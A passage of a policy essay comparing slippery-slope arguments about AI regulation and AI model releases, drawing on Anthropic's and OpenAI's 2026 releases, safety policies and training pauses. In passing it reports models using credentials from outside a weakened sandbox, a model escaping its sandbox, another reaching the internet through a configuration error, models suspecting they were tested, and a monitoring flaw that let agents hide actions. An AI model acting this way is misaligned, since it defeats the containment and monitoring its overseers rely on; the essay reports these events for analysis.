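The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed officials. In early April 2026 the company gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software, an effort it called Project Glasswing. The blog of WaveSpeedAI, a vendor, quotes Anthropic as saying then that it did not plan to make that model generally available, but that its "eventual goal" was for users to deploy models of the same class safely and at scale.

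On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), explained that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public, with filters that hand risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone in less than three months from thinking that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version.

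A critic can read that week in June as Anthropic lowering its standard, but it can also be read more charitably. In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic stressed that safeguards had to be both strong and precise, because attackers and defenders use the same skills. It gave up some precision in Fable 5's filters. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the filters would also catch some legitimate work. The safeguards were probably closer to ready than the announcement suggested, because government testers had been working on them for weeks. Even so, nobody who relied on the announcement would have expected a public release on 9 June.

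The April plan matters more to the slope argument than the week in June, because Anthropic had meant from the beginning to release models of this class and was carrying out that plan in June. As with Amodei's call for a power to block models, the stated aim makes the outcome likely with or without the first step.

The releases since June are mixed evidence. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks on hacking requests fell by about 60 per cent and those on biology by about 40. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, the filters have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, as Penn had predicted in June;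 otherwise, they have become looser. Finding out which is true requires knowing how many harmful requests get through, which the number of blocked requests doesn't show.

Meanwhile the model became more capable. In Anthropic's own test of 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent. But it also behaved better in at least one respect. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model, and most could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. According to the deployment slope argument, risk should rise with each release, but on this measure it fell. The result deserves some caution, because the newest models said more often than other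 recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

### What makes the next release easier

Anthropic's system for vetting customers is a case of cost-lowering. According to the company's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply through a verification programme to use the advanced hacking abilities of four named models "and future models". When Anthropic next decides who should get a new model's most dangerous skills, it will already have a way of choosing them. This makes wider access easier and probably safer, so a person could accept that the mechanism is at work and welcome it.

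Computing contracts could also lower the relative cost of going ahead by raising the cost of stopping. The opinion article published by Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of this. If the payments it cannot cancel were spread evenly, the company would owe about $10 billion every quarter whether or not it released anything. Past releases helped make such contracts possible, because customers' spending persuades suppliers and investors that the company can pay. The contracts then make a pause more expensive than it would have been when the company was smaller and had not signed them.

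No public evidence connects a particular release to these contracts, though. Anthropic could also use the capacity to serve existing models or to run safety work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. A company with spare capacity can afford such monitoring more easily.

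Releases can also create a need for more releases. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It concluded that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need access to the best tools to defend themselves. This resembles Volokh's enforcement-need slope. Once criminals had a hacking-capable model, someone who had opposed releasing any such model might want hospitals and power companies to have a better one.

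The worry about political power concerns the future. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and press reports expected the offering to raise more than $100 billion. The Common Dreams writer argued that once pension funds hold the shares, a "vast investor constituency" will fight any proposal to slow development. He also quoted the draft prospectus, which reportedly describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches as inherent to staying at the frontier. This would be a political-power slope, because earlier releases would have created a new group with a motive to lobby. But the offering hadn't happened yet, and technology companies with huge numbers of shareholders were lobbying about AI before Anthropic planned to sell shares.

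### Rivals and the promise to pause

The developers' own documents give the clearest evidence for an equality slope. Like the voters in Volokh's school voucher example, a developer may prefer that nobody release a certain kind of model but see no point in withholding its own once a rival has released one.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

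The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet just when the clause applies, because a second dangerous model adds less danger once one is already available. The promise to stay more protective sets a minimum, but that minimum falls if the rival's safeguards weaken. Suppose, with invented figures, that three developers have safeguards worth 90, 80 and 50 points, and the weakest releases a high-risk model. The developer at 80 could drop to 55 and still be more protective. If the developer at 90 had a similar clause, it could then cite the rival at 55 and drop to 60. No developer would have broken a rule, and two of the three would have lost most of their lead over the weakest. This is only a possible use of the clause, and OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment it made under it.

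Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause. The first version, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

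When Anthropic (2026) published the new policy, it gave reasons besides competition. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. It also thought that a company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. It wrote that it could have defined them so that they were easy to meet, but this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

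That makes the change partly an administration-cost slope, like the European Union's delay of its high-risk duties. Both replacements were looser, so the same mechanism loosened the EU's law and the promise meant to protect the public from Anthropic's models.

The reference to rivals only partly supports the slope argument, because Anthropic was acting on a prediction. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic describes a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones go ahead, and concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". So it dropped the pledge because it feared future releases and because the tests were ambiguous, not because a rival's release had forced it to.

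The old pledge might not have stopped Fable 5 anyway. The four capability thresholds in the July version cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not hacking. The earlier thresholds recorded in the policy's changelog don't cover hacking either. The pledge could have mattered for Mythos's skill in biology, but officials were worried about its hacking ability.

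Matching rivals can also raise standards. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic's current policy still commits it to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that the risks are contained, but only while it has that lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them, and to delay until it can. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

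### Small revisions and changing attitudes

A small-change slope would show up in Anthropic's changelog, which lists eight revisions from October 2024 to July 2026, five of them since February 2026. Some loosened the policy. In October 2024 the company changed a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing, and it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied one of its security standards to its models, it stopped requiring that standard to withstand sophisticated insiders.

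In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, which it had already revised in April. The threshold depends partly on whether AI systems doing the research have doubled the speed of AI progress. Under the new wording, it isn't crossed if AI tools make the work dramatically faster but a bottleneck elsewhere keeps the overall pace the same. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway improvement and has found this hard to define. That may well be true, but it made both revisions while its models were getting better at research.

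Other revisions made the policy stricter. Anthropic added thresholds for AI research and for state weapons programmes, required outside review of some risk reports, and in April 2026 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Counting only the loosened parts would suggest a slide, just as counting only Illinois's audits would suggest one in state law. Overall, the revisions removed the firmest promise and added more duties to report and explain, roughly as California did in moving from SB 1047 to SB 53.

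Evidence about attitudes is thinner. In April, only a few dozen vetted organisations had access to Mythos-class skills. By November, anyone could buy a filtered version at a lower price than its predecessor. People may well have come to see such models as normal, and may reason that a company wouldn't sell them if they were dangerous. Some of this change would be reasonable, since months of use without a disaster are evidence of safety. But the July hacking incidents and the November exit poll, in which most voters called AI and data centres important to their vote, suggest that the public became more worried as releases continued.

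### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI stopped at least twice, which a company with big contracts and strong rivals wouldn't do if the deployment slope worked as its advocates fear. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking risk in the company's framework.

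In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company was keeping the model back until it could meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

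Anthropic delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws partly on TechCrunch, the company said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

These pauses refute the strong claim that each release makes the next unstoppable. They also count against the equality mechanism, because OpenAI paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and says that pausing hurt it competitively. Its 2025 clause would have let it cite other laboratories' standards as a reason not to pause.

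They are weaker evidence against the milder claim that each release makes stopping harder. Eleven days is a short time, most of the pauses concerned training, and none reversed an earlier release. OpenAI's two pauses came after accidents that had already embarrassed it in public, so they are little evidence of what a company does when a model worries its staff but nothing has gone wrong. Outsiders also couldn't fully check the results. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

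InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, proposed common standards around the start of December. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. They wanted to keep companies that take more precautions from falling behind those that take fewer. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Altman and Brockman had just paused on their own, and they evidently doubted that companies could keep doing so. Their doubt is better evidence for the equality slope than any single release.

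### Would the releases have come anyway?

If Anthropic had never given Mythos Preview to anyone, other developers would still have had similar models by mid-2027 at the latest, by Anthropic's own forecast. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, whose hacking ability had also worried officials, to the public a month after Fable 5. On this evidence, Anthropic's early releases gave the public access to such models months sooner but had little effect on whether the public would get access at all.

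The comparison has a weakness that the matching comparison for laws doesn't have. Each company reasons that the others will go ahead whatever it does. If they all believe this, they all go ahead, and the belief comes true partly because they hold it. A developer therefore can't fully excuse its own release by citing rivals who make the same excuse. The Common Dreams writer called this a collective-action problem and thought only agreements backed by law and inspection could solve it.

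Anthropic also makes a reverse-slope argument for continuing to develop AI. It warns that if careful developers stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", so holding back now makes a worse release later more likely. But a company that predicts a race it is part of is partly announcing its own plans, as were the SB 1047 supporters who expected to join a stricter coalition. This objection is weaker if the company's rivals would carry on without it.

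### The three claims compared

The table compares the deployment slope with the two claims about regulation. "Shown" means the mechanism has already pushed in the feared direction, even if the feared outcome hasn't arrived. "Plausible" means its conditions seem to hold but no clear case exists. "Absent" means its conditions don't hold or the record points the other way.

| Mechanism | Compute threshold leads to licensing | Liability ends open models | Each release leads to a riskier one |
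|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-lowering | Shown for smaller steps: Illinois added audits to California's text. Plausible for a licence | Absent: no limit on open weights has reused a liability law | Shown for wider access, through existing vetting. Plausible for computing contracts |
| Enforcement need | Plausible: regulators can't check reported compute, but have accepted this | Plausible: nobody may catch the misuser, though no case has tested it | Plausible: attackers' models give defenders a reason to want better ones |
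| Equality | Absent: states spared smaller developers and did not extend the heavier duties to them | Absent: lawmakers made exceptions for open projects | Shown for promises: Anthropic cited rivals when it dropped its pledge |
| Administration cost | Absent: Europe's difficulties led to delay | Absent: California loosened a rule that open projects couldn't follow | Shown for promises: ambiguous thresholds helped end the pledge |
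| Attitudes | Plausible: Illinois's near-unanimous vote may reflect familiarity | Plausible: juries may come to expect more care | Plausible: restricted skills became an ordinary product, but public worry grew |
| Small changes | Plausible: technical guidelines can widen or narrow coverage | Absent: SB 1047's successive drafts became kinder to open release | Plausible: Anthropic's many revisions went both ways |
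| Political power | Plausible: auditors have gained a market, and new offices will report from 2027 | Absent: the best-organised groups oppose limits on open models | Plausible: public shareholders would gain a stake in continued releases |

The deployment slope has more entries marked "shown" than the others, but two of them concern what companies promise. Nobody has traced an unsafe release to an earlier safe one. The threshold claim is also only partly supported, since the state laws became somewhat stricter after SB 53 but none requires a licence.

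### How laws and releases differ

Far fewer people decide on a release than on a law. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve if the company is relying heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risks. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. SB 1047, by contrast, passed both houses and was still vetoed. A release has fewer points at which somebody can block it, which makes the deployment slope more slippery but also makes stopping easier. OpenAI halted its training without asking anyone's permission, whereas a legislature that regretted a law would need months and a majority to repeal it.

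No outside official has a reliable way to block an AI release in the United States. The state laws don't forbid any releases, and the Commerce Department had to stretch an export law to stop Fable 5. California does require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, but Anthropic uses a separate document to meet that requirement, so it can weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing its legal obligations.

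The second big difference is how easily a decision can be reversed, which for AI depends on the kind of release. Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on his first day, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, but nobody can recall published weights. Even a closed model leaves things behind, such as software flaws it has found or a rival model trained on its outputs. Irreversibility raises the harm in the comparison because a mistake does more damage, but it doesn't make the next release more likely. Laws can also be hard to undo in practice, as Howard warned with leaded petrol, but a bad law rarely becomes physically impossible to withdraw.

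AI releases also come faster than AI laws. Ball gave his forecast ten to twenty years, and New York and Illinois took about eight months to add to what California had done. Mythos went from 50 partners to the public in about nine weeks. A fast slope gives voters and officials less time to notice it and object, but it also produces evidence quickly. By 2027 there will have been many more model releases than frontier AI laws to learn from.

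Outsiders can follow legislation more easily than company decisions, because they can compare a bill's drafts and see how legislators voted, but for companies they depend on what the developer publishes. The figures for Anthropic's computing contracts come from press reports about a prospectus that wasn't yet public. OpenAI has released a record of how well its models predict text, which it suggests as a basis for common limits, but the numbers come from its internal code and nobody else can check them. A lack of evidence for the deployment slope is therefore weaker evidence against it than a lack of evidence for the licensing slope would be, since more of it may be hidden. But people who claim there is a deployment slope still have to support it with something, and "the evidence is secret" could be said of every company, including the careful ones. Governments hide things too, as with Commerce's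 June letter and the White House's testing framework.

### Does a theory about legislatures fit a company?

One fair objection is that Volokh's examples, which are about voters, legislators and judges, don't carry over to companies deploying AI. A company has no 55 per cent threshold and no bloc of moderates who can be outvoted. More seriously, Volokh's definition requires *other people* to make the later decision, but a company that releases one model and then another makes both decisions itself. In the footnote with Schauer's smokers, Volokh puts the fear of slipping oneself outside the scope of his article, though he thought some of his framework might apply.

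The objection is partly right. Slippery slopes made of small changes work on people who aren't paying attention, and executives pay close attention to what their own company releases. Such slopes can affect the public and regulators, but they can't explain why managers would approve something they used to reject. If managers' aims stayed the same and they foresaw every drawback, they would have no reason to loosen their standards.

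The mechanisms that matter most for deployment still apply. When OpenAI reacts to a rival's release, someone else took the first step, as in the situation Volokh describes. Boards, shareholders and managers also change, so the people who decide on a release in 2030 may not be those who signed a computing contract in 2026. Fixed costs change the calculation for any decision-maker, whether or not there is a vote.

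Companies have also acted as if they feared their own future choices. Anthropic's old pledge bound the company in advance, which an organisation doesn't need if it expects to keep its present judgment under pressure. The company released itself from the pledge when that pressure seemed likely to come. A board member explained the change by writing that Anthropic no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

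The objection that slope mechanisms can't operate in small organisations would also undermine a good part of Ball's account. The Frontier Model Division he describes is a small office whose staff make many decisions in a row and have a budget to defend. In that respect it looks more like a company than a legislature.

### Applying one standard

An opponent of SB 1047 who believes that a government office will look for work to justify its budget should also expect a company with $10 billion of bills each quarter to look for things to sell. Someone who says that a reporting rule will make licensing easier to introduce should accept that a vetting programme makes the next restricted release easier. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI developers, called the slippery slope an inevitability when writing about speech rules. If he is right about institutions in general, the same should apply to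 the companies he funds, unless he can explain why they are exempt.

Supporters of regulation have the same problem. Those who think each AI release prepares the way for the next should accept that California's register of auditors prepares the way for required audits. They can't treat nine weeks of Mythos as proof of a slope while calling the year in which state laws grew stricter too short to judge. Deployment and regulation are also connected. GovAI notes that company safety policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Companies adopted these policies voluntarily, partly to keep releases safe, and the policies made the laws easier to write.

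Both arguments also have to meet the same standard of proof. An opponent of rules may ask for an AI release that provably would not have happened without the previous one. Nobody can provide that, just as nobody can prove that a licence would not exist without a compute threshold. It is reasonable to demand such proof before acting, but doing so means giving up both arguments. Anyone who accepts a plausible mechanism and some supporting documents instead has to take both seriously.

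A slippery-slope mechanism applies in a new setting only if its conditions hold there. The equality slope is strong among companies because they compete for the same customers. States compete less directly, and New York weakened its bill when it compared itself with California. The enforcement problem with open models arises when nobody can find the person misusing the model, so it largely doesn't apply to a closed model whose developer can see users' requests.

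People who accept the same slippery-slope mechanisms for regulation and deployment can still disagree about what to do. Volokh points out that creating a police force may lead to arming it, and in some places has led to a police state, yet people accept police forces because they need them. Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by June 2026, a large direct benefit to weigh against any risk from later releases. A limited reporting rule may also have a large benefit. Someone who assigns both slopes the same probability can support the rule and oppose the release if they expect a catastrophe from a bad release but only some lost innovation from a licence. Someone who fears concentrated government power more than misuse can reach the opposite conclusion from the same probabilities.

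Volokh's remedies also work in both domains. A statute can include a spending floor that officials can't lower, and a computing contract can let a developer pause for safety without penalty. The Common Dreams writer wanted American securities regulators to make Anthropic disclose whether its contracts allowed this. Legislators can agree on an evaluation method before they pass a rule, and a developer can state before training a model which test results would stop its release. Anthropic's first policy tried to do that and failed, partly because the test results were unclear. A legislature that wrote a capability trigger into law would have the same trouble with the tests, but would need another vote to drop the rule.
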